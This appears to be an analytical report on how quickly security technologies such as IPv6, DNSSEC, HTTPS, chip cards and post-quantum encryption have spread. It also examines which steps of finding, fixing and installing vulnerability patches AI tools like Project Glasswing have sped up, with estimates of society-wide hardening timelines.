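An early specification didn't speed up adoption much, judging by IPv6 and DNSSEC. Whisper's *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025) reports that DNSSEC signing grew only 8% in 2025 among names under generic top-level domains, 4.7% of which were signed. At that rate, the signed share would take almost ten more years to reach 10%.

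Each fitted time comes from two adoption figures. The calculation is

10-to-90 time = 4.39 × years between the figures / change in log-odds

- HTTPS in Chrome went from about 38% of page loads in 2015 to 97% in 2020, taking the middle of the ranges that Thompson and colleagues give. Its log-odds rose from −0.49 to 3.48, a change of 3.97 in five years, so the 10-to-90 time is 5.5 years.
- Post-quantum key agreement went from 1.8% of connections to Cloudflare in early 2024 to 50% of human traffic in October 2025. Its log-odds rose by 4.00 in about 1.7 years, which gives 1.9 years.
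- IPv6 had just passed 8% at Google in September 2015, according to York (2015), in *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6*, and it reached 50% in March 2026. Its log-odds rose by 2.44 in 10.5 years, which gives 19 years.

These estimates are rough because each rests on only two data points, and they vary a lot with the choice of dates and data. Extending the post-quantum calculation to December 2026 gives about two and a half years, and using APNIC's figures for IPv6 since 2020 gives 33 years. The estimates for HTTPS range from four to seven years. Post-quantum encryption and HTTPS were both clearly much faster than IPv6, but the evidence doesn't firmly establish that post-quantum encryption will finish faster than HTTPS did.

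### What did earlier theories predict?

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, studied why a technology that would benefit many people may never get started. Their model is a more general version of the DNSSEC calculation, in which signing pays only if enough visitors' resolvers check signatures. In one form, the benefit to each adopter is

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx)

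Here x is the share of people who have adopted, and Q depends on how large the benefit would be if everyone did. People adopt when B(x) is greater than their cost, c. Adoption therefore has a tipping point, after which it continues without outside help:

x* = (e^c − 1) / Q

Suppose the technology is worth 3 units to each adopter once everyone has adopted it, which makes Q about 19. If adopting costs 2 units, it isn't worthwhile until a third of people have done it. This tipping point drops to 9% if the cost falls to 1 unit, and to 0.6% at 0.1 units. Cheaper labour, including AI labour, could therefore greatly help a technology of this kind to spread. But if the full benefit is smaller than the cost, there is no tipping point. This may be true of DNSSEC for many domain owners, since HTTPS already gives them most of what they want.

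Ozment and Schechter listed six ways to get a security technology past the tipping point. A government can order everyone, or only some people, to adopt it. Engineers can bundle it with something people want, or design it to be useful inside a single organisation. A group can agree to adopt it together, or somebody can pay part of the cost.

SSH is an example of adoption inside organisations. It lets administrators control a distant computer over an encrypted connection, and it largely replaced telnet, which sent passwords unencrypted. A company could switch its own staff and servers and get nearly all the benefit at once. SSH also did everything telnet did and was easier to use, according to Rosasco and Larochelle's *Lessons from the Success of SSH*.

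Requiring some people to adopt a technology may not be enough to make it widespread. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, but in 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 certificates in the world, compared with 40 million .com names.

Ozment and Schechter also expected DNSSEC to be widely adopted "by those who would benefit from it", though they didn't say how soon. Their reasons were that the US government was planning to require DNSSEC in its own agencies and was paying for free software, and that other engineers were designing features that relied on DNSSEC. Limiting the forecast to those who would benefit makes it hard to refute, but most readers would have taken it to mean more than 7% of domains after 19 years.

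Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, compared successful and unsuccessful internet protocols. They concluded that a protocol's initial success depends most on meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters before everybody else joins. Good technical design made little difference. WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, was badly flawed but spread widely because anyone could turn it on for their own network and there was no alternative.

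Their two conditions account for IPv6 and DNSSEC fairly well, and they also fit secure routing. Gill, Schapira and Goldberg note in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* that protocols for verifying a whole route give no security benefit until many networks use them.

Geoff Huston, writing for APNIC, puts more weight on customers. He points out that the mobile internet and video streaming spread quickly because users wanted them and would pay for them, while IPv6 and DNSSEC spread slowly without that demand. This explains well why operators neglect DNSSEC, but it can't explain post-quantum encryption, the fastest rollout in the table. Hardly anyone asked for it, and most people who have it don't know they do.

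### Did government orders work?

The US government has repeatedly ordered its agencies to adopt DNSSEC and IPv6.

| Order | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNSSEC, 2008 | Sign all federal .gov domains by December 2009 | Under 30% on time, 54% by March 2012 |
| IPv6, 2005 | Make agencies' main networks able to carry IPv6 by June 2008 | Agencies mostly passed the test but made little use of IPv6 |
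| IPv6, 2010 | Put public websites on IPv6 by September 2012 | Many agencies had no public IPv6 website five years later |
| IPv6, 2020 | Run 80% of networked equipment on IPv6 alone by September 2025 | No agency had announced success by October 2025 |

After a much more practical way to plant false DNS answers was disclosed, OMB (2008), the White House budget office, ordered agencies that same month to sign their domains with DNSSEC. In slides for a talk, NIST's Scott Rose (2012) called early progress "not good", with errors in more than 10% of the signed domains. In the third quarter of 2010, months after the deadline, 421 of 1,185 federal domains (36%) had complete signatures, according to Dark Reading's *New report shows DNSSEC adoption slow within the .gov community*.

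Agencies made better progress with DNSSEC in 2011, when the government set up a team to help them. The team gave administrators free training and a private mailing list. The Department of Homeland Security also began scanning agencies' domains and sending reports to administrators every week and to agencies' technology chiefs every month. *Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government* (Rose, 2012) credits the monitoring with much of the improvement. Before the monitoring started, a month's scans found 72 errors, and those caused by expired signatures lasted six days on average. A year later, a month's scans found 15 errors, and those caused by expired signatures lasted two days.

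Monitoring probably helped, but it began at the same time as the training. Agencies were also deleting domains they no longer needed, which raises the signed share even if no more domains are signed.

By the end of 2016, about 88% of the .gov domains that researchers measured had signatures, compared with about 0.5% of .com, according to the Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016). The order therefore seems to have had a very large effect, though seven years after its deadline. A curve from 30% at the deadline to 88% at the end of 2016 gives a 10-to-90 time of about 11 years, which is slow for a single government with a few thousand domains.

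The IPv6 orders did worse. Agencies could satisfy the first without changing much, since they only had to show that their main networks could carry IPv6 traffic. For the second, CircleID's *Study Finds IPv6 Adoption Still Lagging in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2018) describes an analysis of eight years of DNS data that found real progress, but also that many agencies had still not adopted IPv6.

The 2020 order was much more ambitious because it required agencies to switch off IPv4 on most of their equipment. HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, takes the lack of announcements as a strong sign that agencies fell well short. It seems unlikely that every agency succeeded without announcing it. The article attributes the shortfall to old systems, tight budgets, a shortage of skills, partial IPv6 support in products, and a reluctance to disturb working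 networks. It adds that agencies faced no real consequences for missing the deadline.

Publishing the results wasn't enough to fix this. NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status* posts daily results on both technologies for federal websites, mail and DNS. The size of the job probably explains the difference better. One team can sign a domain, but running a network on IPv6 alone may mean replacing equipment, security tools and old applications across an agency.

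Goldberg and Voci are more positive about these orders, citing IPv6, RPKI and DNSSEC as cases where federal purchasing helped spread a technology through industry. The orders may well have led manufacturers to add support to their products. But there is little sign that they persuaded many private owners to use these technologies, since DNSSEC adoption in .com was 0.5% eight years after the DNSSEC order.

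Paying intermediaries got far more domains signed than the federal order did. In the Netherlands, registrars got a discount for signed domains, and in 2016 more than 2.5 million .nl names were signed, about 45% of the total. The federal order can't have produced more than a few thousand.

Other governments also had mixed results with IPv6. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, reports that South Korea and Japan offered tax breaks, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it, but judges that few of these measures had much effect. Yet HSToday reports that Belgium became the first country to pass 50% adoption, in 2016. Either Belgium's rule worked better than Thaler thought, or Belgian providers had other reasons to adopt IPv6.

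### Making shops pay for fraud

A different kind of deadline helped bring chip cards to American shops. The data on a payment card's magnetic stripe never changes, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied card won't work in a shop that reads the chip.

Europe had used chip cards for years, but American shops had little reason to buy new terminals. If somebody used a counterfeit card, the bank that had issued the real one usually took the loss, even though the shop could have prevented the fraud. This is a clear example of Anderson and Moore's argument, in *The Economics of Information Security*, that incentives matter as much as technical design.

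On 1 October 2015 the major card networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud. If a customer's card had a chip and the shop could only read the stripe, the shop's side now paid. Shops didn't have to buy chip terminals, but those that didn't could expect to be charged for fraud.

Visa counted about 392,000 American shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015. By March 2019 it counted 3.7 million, which it put at 80% of the total. If the total stayed about the same, the share in 2015 was about 8.5%, and the 10-to-90 time was roughly four years. But Visa had announced the switch to chip cards in August 2011, more than seven years before shops reached 80%.

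Visa also reported that counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at shops that had switched to chips. But total card fraud didn't fall, at least at first. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimates that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. A chip doesn't protect purchases where the customer types the card number into a website. Some of the increase would have happened anyway as online shopping grew, but criminals probably also moved to the easier target.

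A penalty only works if the people imposing it are willing to enforce it, and that is harder when many businesses can't afford to comply. Replacing the card reader in a fuel pump costs far more than replacing one on a shop counter, so the card networks gave petrol stations until October 2017. They then postponed the deadline twice, eventually to April 2021.

### Testing the explanations

The grid below scores four fast rollouts and three slow ones on seven factors that might speed up adoption. The scores are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

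| | Post-quantum in browsers | US chip cards | HTTPS | Required MFA, GitHub | Optional MFA, Twitter | IPv6 | DNSSEC signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few gatekeepers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| On by default | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Free and automated | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Works with systems that haven't upgraded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
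| Useful to the first adopter | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Visible penalty for laggards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mandate with a deadline | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Speed | 2–5 years | About 4 years | About 5.5 years | 95% of those told to enrol, in about a year | About 35 years | 19–33 years | Below 10% |

Few gatekeepers and a visible penalty are the best predictors of a fast rollout, with one exception each. Twitter controlled its own login page and could have required MFA, as GitHub did, but it left the choice to users. Post-quantum encryption spread quickly without any penalty, because Chrome's users didn't have to decide anything.

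In all four fast cases, a gatekeeper used its power. This explanation is partly circular, since a browser maker that turns a feature on for everyone has more or less completed its half of the rollout. So to forecast a new rollout, we need to know when gatekeepers are willing to act.

Companies seem to impose security changes when they can do so without breaking much or losing customers. Chrome spent years getting faulty network equipment fixed before it turned on post-quantum encryption, and it made warnings about HTTP the default only when few sites would trigger them. GitHub could be strict because programmers' work often depends on their accounts, whereas many Twitter users might have left if Twitter had been as strict.

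Rivals can also reduce this risk by acting together. Thaler describes how large websites turned on IPv6 for one day in 2011. If it had failed for some users, they would have had trouble with all the big sites at once and no reason to blame any one site. The trial went well, and some sites left IPv6 on.

Several of the other factors predict less than one might expect:

- Usefulness to the first adopter didn't make people choose MFA. The benefit was real, but most people didn't expect an attacker to target them and did notice the extra step.
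- Compatibility with old systems didn't rescue DNSSEC, which does no harm to resolvers that ignore it. Compatibility also lets people put off the change indefinitely, and Thaler warns that running two protocols side by side gives attackers a choice of the weaker one.
- Free, automated tools weren't necessary for chip cards, since shops bought their own terminals. They mattered much more for small websites, whose owners had less to lose by staying on HTTP.

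Turning a technology on by default can also raise its adoption figure without delivering its benefit. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets a network warn computers that it is becoming overloaded, so they slow down before it loses data. Early attempts to use it crashed some home routers, and deployment stalled. In the late 2000s the makers of Linux and Windows began shipping servers that would use ECN if another computer requested it. Support among the million most popular websites then rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 11% in 2011 and 65% in late 2014, with a 10-to-90 time of about six years. But the browsers and phones connecting to those sites mostly didn't request ECN, so in 2017 Thaler was still only hoping that the benefits would follow.

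A gatekeeper is not always necessary. SSH spread one organisation at a time, and so can any defence that a company can install by itself and benefit from immediately, which includes most patches.

### How much can so few cases prove?

Seven cases are too few to show which of the seven factors made rollouts fast. If coin tosses had decided every score in the grid, there would still be a 36% chance that at least one factor matched the fast and slow cases with no more than one exception, and about a 7% chance that two or more did, as happened here. The evidence is weaker than the 7% suggests, because anyone filling in such a grid already knows which rollouts succeeded.

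The factors also tend to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, free certificates and browser warnings both reached websites within a few years.

Successes are also easier to study, because people build public dashboards for technologies that are in use and rarely chart the adoption of those that aren't. Thaler and Aboba include some failures in their comparison and acknowledge that failed designs can have the same strengths as successful ones. Looking only at successes would make those strengths seem to be more reliable predictors of success than they are.

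Comparing groups that had the same technology but different circumstances gives somewhat better evidence. HTTPS was available to small sites at both Cloudflare and GoDaddy, and DNSSEC to owners of both .nl and .com names. In both comparisons, adoption was far higher where a hosting company or registrar had a reason to do the work for its customers, although neither difference exactly measures the effect of price or discounts.

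## Which steps of finding and fixing vulnerabilities has AI shortened?

AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster, and it can often draft the fix. It has sped up review and release much less, particularly in volunteer-run projects, and there is no good evidence yet that it has sped up installation. Installation is often the slowest step, as it was for the hospitals that WannaCry disrupted.

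### Why speeding up two steps isn't enough

Getting rid of a vulnerability takes seven steps:

1. **Find.** A person or program notices code that an attacker might be able to exploit.
2. **Confirm.** Somebody reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. **Report.** The finder tells the people who maintain the software.
4. **Write the fix.**
5. **Review.** The maintainers check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.
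6. **Release.** They publish a new version.
7. **Install.** Operators and users put the new version on their machines.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the speed-up for the whole job is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table below uses invented numbers and merges some of the steps. In it, AI makes finding and fixing vulnerabilities ten times faster, and the other steps take as long as before.

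| Step | Days before | Days after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | 60 | 6 |
| Fix | 30 | 3 |
| Release | 30 | 30 |
| Install | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 300 | 219 |

Finding and fixing take 90 of the 300 days, so p is 0.3 and the whole process becomes only 1.37 times faster. If AI did both instantly, the process would still take 210 days. Halving the installation time would save as much time.

Amdahl's law accounts for the time a single flaw spends in each step, but when AI finds many flaws at once, they also have to wait in a queue. Suppose a volunteer can fix ten flaws a month and used to receive about ten reports a month. If AI raises that to 40, the backlog grows by 30 a month, and after a year a new report has to wait three years. Finding flaws faster then delays their fixes, unless the volunteer can pick out the few reports that matter.

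### Project Glasswing

The best public data on these steps come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It had held the model back from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and it wanted defenders to search their code before attackers had anything as capable.

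Anthropic itself also ran the model on open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only this part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it.

For open-source software, one of six outside security firms normally reproduces each flaw the model reports, rates its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes to the maintainers. Anthropic generally waits 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

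By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the number of reports and patches as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November. All the figures in this table are Anthropic's own.

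| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376, of any severity |
| Share of those confirmed as real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The 97 patches in May were 6% of the reports, but it was too early to tell how many reports would eventually lead to a fix. If someone sent 100 reports a week and maintainers fixed every one after exactly 60 days, there would be 600 reports and no fixes after six weeks, even though all of them would eventually be fixed. Most of Anthropic's reports were still inside the 90-day window in May, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement.

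Anthropic also wrote that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that already had a patch, so it leaves out the ones that were taking longer to fix.

In the May figures, 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had patches, or 14%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* mistakenly applied that 14% to more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, which made the figures look worse than they were. Most of the 10,000 were in the partners' own software, and Anthropic gave no overall patch count for those.

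By November the patched share had doubled to 12%. That figure still mixes old and recent reports, but all the reports sent by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of the early reports would have had no known fix. The true unpatched share could be somewhat lower if Anthropic missed patches or later discarded some early reports as duplicates. Still, the 90-day window no longer explains why so many reports were unpatched.

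Between the two dates, Anthropic's models found about 91 possible vulnerabilities a day. The number reported rose by about 21 a day, and the number patched by about three. At that rate of patching, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years, even if no more reports arrived.

### A dispute over the count

The security company VulnCheck was much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September, based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of progress.

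VulnCheck also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to more than 1,600 in two months. The jump mostly reflects Anthropic cleaning up its records, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic marks flaws already known elsewhere as withdrawn, not as duplicates. The duplicates are still bad news for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of them.

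VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. Attackers are known to have used two of them. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, treats that low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had found the flaws first, so it is weak evidence of exaggeration.

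### What counts as a real vulnerability?

The 94.2% confirmed as real is a share of only the findings that outside firms have checked, which are a sixth of the total. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers may never fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

Checking possible vulnerabilities became a bottleneck almost immediately. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 8 October it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic then opened OSS Scanner, which scans a project if its maintainers ask and sends them the results to check themselves. By November, 63% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's review.

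The curl project joined and received 45 reports on 5 November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what its maintainers concluded:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no security impact.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The model found a real problem in the code in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, which is close to Anthropic's figure for confirmed findings. But only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, and 80% were ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, ordinary bugs made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received. Some of the difference is because curl has been raising its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Few projects are as well tested as curl, so the model may find more serious flaws elsewhere.

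AI has therefore sped up part of the confirmation step. It can usually show that a bug exists and how to reproduce it, but people who know how others use the software still have to decide whether the bug matters. Stenberg adds that the reports are far too long, which slows those people down.

According to Cornelißen, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports in public since 26 October so that anyone can help assess them. This adds reviewers, but it also lets attackers see these flaws before a fix is ready.

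### Who gets fixes out quickly?

Organisations that own their code and employ people to maintain it have moved much faster than volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Businesses have also used Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. Anthropic reports that customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day, using a model that was already publicly available. Nobody has published how many flaws the tool found in that time or how serious they were, so the share that customers fixed is unknown. But the count suggests that people can fix AI-discovered flaws quickly when they don't need someone else's permission to change the code.

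Volunteers have less time and didn't choose the workload. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow its reports so they had time to design patches. In late May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported.

Sending fewer, better-checked reports seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Every report gets a second check and comes with a demonstration of the flaw. The comparison with Anthropic's 12% is rough because the projects and the age of the reports differ. Anthropic also can't do such careful checking fast enough for 38,000 findings.

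Companies can also pay people to do the work that volunteers can't. Lightwell, a project run by the software company Red Hat, had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by early October, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

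### AI that writes and tests the fix

An AI system for repairing vulnerabilities usually starts with an input that makes the program fail. It traces the failure to its cause, changes the code, and rebuilds the program. It then checks that the same input no longer makes the program fail and that the project's existing tests still pass. Some systems also try thousands of new inputs or use a second model to check the change for mistakes.

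DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested how well systems could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws planted in real open-source programs and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. An average patch took about 45 minutes, so writing a fix no longer has to take weeks. But the patches only had to pass the competition's own checks, and a maintainer might still reject one because it is hard to read or changes how the program behaves.

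Google's figures for CodeMender come closer to measuring acceptance. When Google announced the tool in October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes over six months, some in programs with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. Google didn't say how many patches its researchers or the maintainers had rejected, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated from the announcement.

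OpenAI launched a similar system, Aardvark, in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have agents of their own for finding and fixing flaws in-house (TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*). Aardvark tries to trigger a suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the program, then attaches a proposed patch for a person to review. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, but this figure doesn't measure how often developers accepted its patches.

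At curl, some of the patches that came with Anthropic's reports were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Of the 41 bugs, 11 were still open when Stenberg, who maintains curl, described the results. His account covers only one project, but he wasn't selling a product.

Anthropic's tools also leave the final decision to a person. Claude Security drafts instructions for a patch, which the user can work through with Claude (Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*). CyberScoop describes the aim as reducing much of a security review to a few clicks, with the user approving the changes. Such quick approval would save a lot of time, but it could let through a harmful patch like the one suggested to curl.

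### The government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told several agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order covers almost every step, since the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws, prioritize fixes and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary.

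The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), AI developers and other companies submit vulnerabilities that their systems have found. Gold Eagle checks the reports, merges those that describe the same flaw, and passes them on through CISA's existing system for contacting software makers. It also tells operators which flaws need attention first.

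Merging duplicate reports could save maintainers a lot of time. Anthropic sent many duplicates of its own findings, and several companies scanning the same library will presumably find many of the same bugs. Ranking the flaws is useful too, since attackers exploit only a small fraction of them.

But Gold Eagle can't make anyone write or install a patch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, with no power to order companies to fix flaws. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that analysts were asking from the start whether it would get flaws fixed or only find more of them. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts called the government's promises overblown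 but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

A central collection of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target. Luta Security, a company that advises on handling vulnerability reports, warns that attackers could break into one organisation instead of a thousand. It would prefer governments to consider making software vendors liable for flaws, and to pay the open-source maintainers who fix them.

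### Operation Patchlight

*Operation Patchlight* (IFP, August 2025), by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is a more expensive plan that would pay for installing fixes as well as making them. It would cost $2.4 billion over three years, funded by government, charities and industry. Of that, $1.4 billion would go to nonprofits that find and fix flaws in important open-source code. The money would cover people as well as AI, including staff to inspect the patches and contact maintainers.

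The remaining $1 billion would fund AI tools for the small teams that run computer systems at places such as hospitals and power plants. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion worth of free or discounted AI a year for five years.

The proposed assistant works through the administrator's usual email and chat. When a new patch conflicts with other software, the assistant suggests the changes needed to make them work together and writes the documentation. This is meant to reduce the fear of breaking something, one of the main reasons operators delay patches.

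American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to IFP. If installation took that long in the invented example above, the total would be 611 days. Making finding and fixing ten times faster would then make the whole process only 1.15 times as fast, while halving the installation time would make it 1.67 times as fast. But an assistant would probably help less with a scanner or infusion pump than with an office server, because the hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to supply or approve the update.

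Parts of the plan have since appeared on a smaller scale. Anthropic's $35 million fund is a fortieth of what Brundage wanted for open-source code. Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools. But the grant money it directs officials to look for is for detecting vulnerabilities, the step that AI has already sped up most.

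### Has the bottleneck only moved?

This evidence may mean that AI has moved the bottleneck to people. Stenberg's account and the slow growth in patches both support this reading. Anthropic also calls human checking "the rate limiting step", although it sells the model and so has an interest in saying that the model isn't the bottleneck.

Luta Security goes further and argues that "bug identification was never the bottleneck". This is true of flaws like the one WannaCry used, which already had a patch. The claim is less convincing for Firefox, where well-paid engineers had overlooked hundreds of flaws until a model found them.

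The other interpretation is that AI will take over the later steps next, and some of this has already happened. Models now reproduce most of the bugs they find, and in DARPA's contest they wrote and tested many fixes without human help. When Bun's creator had AI translate the program into Rust, other copies of the model reviewed each change. Mozilla and Claude Security's customers show that an organisation that controls its own code can fix bugs as fast as they are found, at least for a while.

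Automating the later steps also doesn't require a separate effort for every flaw. Firefox users got all 271 fixes in one update, which installed automatically for most of them. Anthropic reports that Palo Alto Networks released five times as many patches as usual in one version. Its customers still had only one update to install, though they may have had more to test.

The first interpretation fits volunteer projects better at the moment, and the second fits companies that maintain their own software. Volunteers will probably also get much faster at confirming vulnerabilities and writing fixes, since they are limited mostly by labour and the quality of the AI's judgement, and AI developers are working on both. Review may be slower to change, because a maintainer who accepts a patch has to look after the code for years.

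So far there is little evidence that AI has sped up the installation of patches. Anthropic wrote in May that "patched software is being rolled out much more quickly", but its examples were companies that found more flaws and released more patches, and it gave no figures for how soon customers installed them. It also notes that its dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if few people have installed it. One of those fixes was for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw let attackers forge certificates, and as with curl, many of those devices will get the fix only if their manufacturers send out an update.

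## How long would society-wide hardening take, and are these precedents the right guide?

At the pace of past rollouts, a major security change would take about four years to reach 90% of browsers, phones and large cloud services. It would take about eight years for professionally run servers, ten for small organisations and 18 for industrial equipment. Simple patches would spread much faster. These are all rough estimates. AI could make some of these rollouts much shorter, mainly by installing changes rather than writing them.

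### An estimate for four kinds of system

Each range starts from when operators can get a finished, tested change. The short end is mostly for a patch that changes nothing else, and the long end is for a change in how systems work, such as new encryption. In the third row, both ends are for larger changes.

| Type of system | 50% | 90% | 99% | Precedents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browsers, phones, large clouds | Days to 1.5 years | Weeks to 4 years | 2 to 7 years | Automatic updates; post-quantum encryption in browsers |
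| Professionally run servers | 2.5 weeks to 5 years | 9 months to 8 years | 3.5 to 11 years | Patching by Qualys's customers; post-quantum encryption on origin servers |
| Small organisations, unmaintained devices | 2.5 to 3.5 years | 6 to 10 years | 7 to 20 years | HTTPS on small sites; replacement of old devices |
| Long-lived industrial equipment | 1 to 10 years | 3 to 18 years | 6 to 20 years | Hospital updates; replacement of old equipment |

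For browsers, phones and clouds, the company that makes the software can usually install the change itself. CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled about 8.5 million computers within 78 minutes, which shows how fast a central update can spread if nobody tests it first. Careful companies release updates in stages, which takes days or weeks. The short end of this row is a judgement, including the two years for phones that no longer get updates. The long end comes from post-quantum key agreement, which covered half of human traffic to Cloudflare 19 months after Chrome made it the default on desktop. If growth continues at its recent pace, the share will reach 90% in 2028 and 99% in 2031.

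The short end of the range for servers comes from Qualys's customers, who closed half of their urgent cases in two and a half weeks and 90% in nine months. The 99% figure assumes that they keep closing the rest as slowly as they did at the end of the first year. The long end follows origin servers from September 2023, when Cloudflare first offered them post-quantum key agreement, and extends the 2026 trend to 2034. Many companies also have to find out what they run before they can change it. *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can't see or change* (Kerner, 2026) describes how hard it is to find vulnerable cryptography in old systems and in products that a supplier controls.

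Small organisations resemble the small websites that moved to HTTPS after Let's Encrypt opened in December 2015. About 45% of the smaller sites in the top million supported HTTPS in August 2017, and about 90% of all the sites W3Techs surveyed used it by default in 2026. The two surveys count different things, but a curve through both figures reaches 50% about two and a half years after Let's Encrypt opened, 90% after ten years and 99% after 20.

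A router that no longer gets updates stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it. Suppose such devices last seven years and their ages are evenly spread. If shops sold only hardened models from now on, owners would replace half of the old ones in three and a half years and 90% in a little over six.

The same reasoning gives 18 years for industrial equipment that lasts 20 years and can't be retrofitted. Both lifetimes are assumptions. For equipment that owners can patch, the closest figure is the 491 days that American hospitals take on average to apply critical updates. If they applied a steady fraction of the outstanding updates each month, they would have applied 90% of them after about three years.

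The 18 years also start only once every new machine is secure, which hasn't happened yet. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Owners also don't retire all equipment on schedule. If they instead replaced 5% of the remaining old machines each year, whatever their age, reaching 90% would take 45 years.

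### Changing the assumptions

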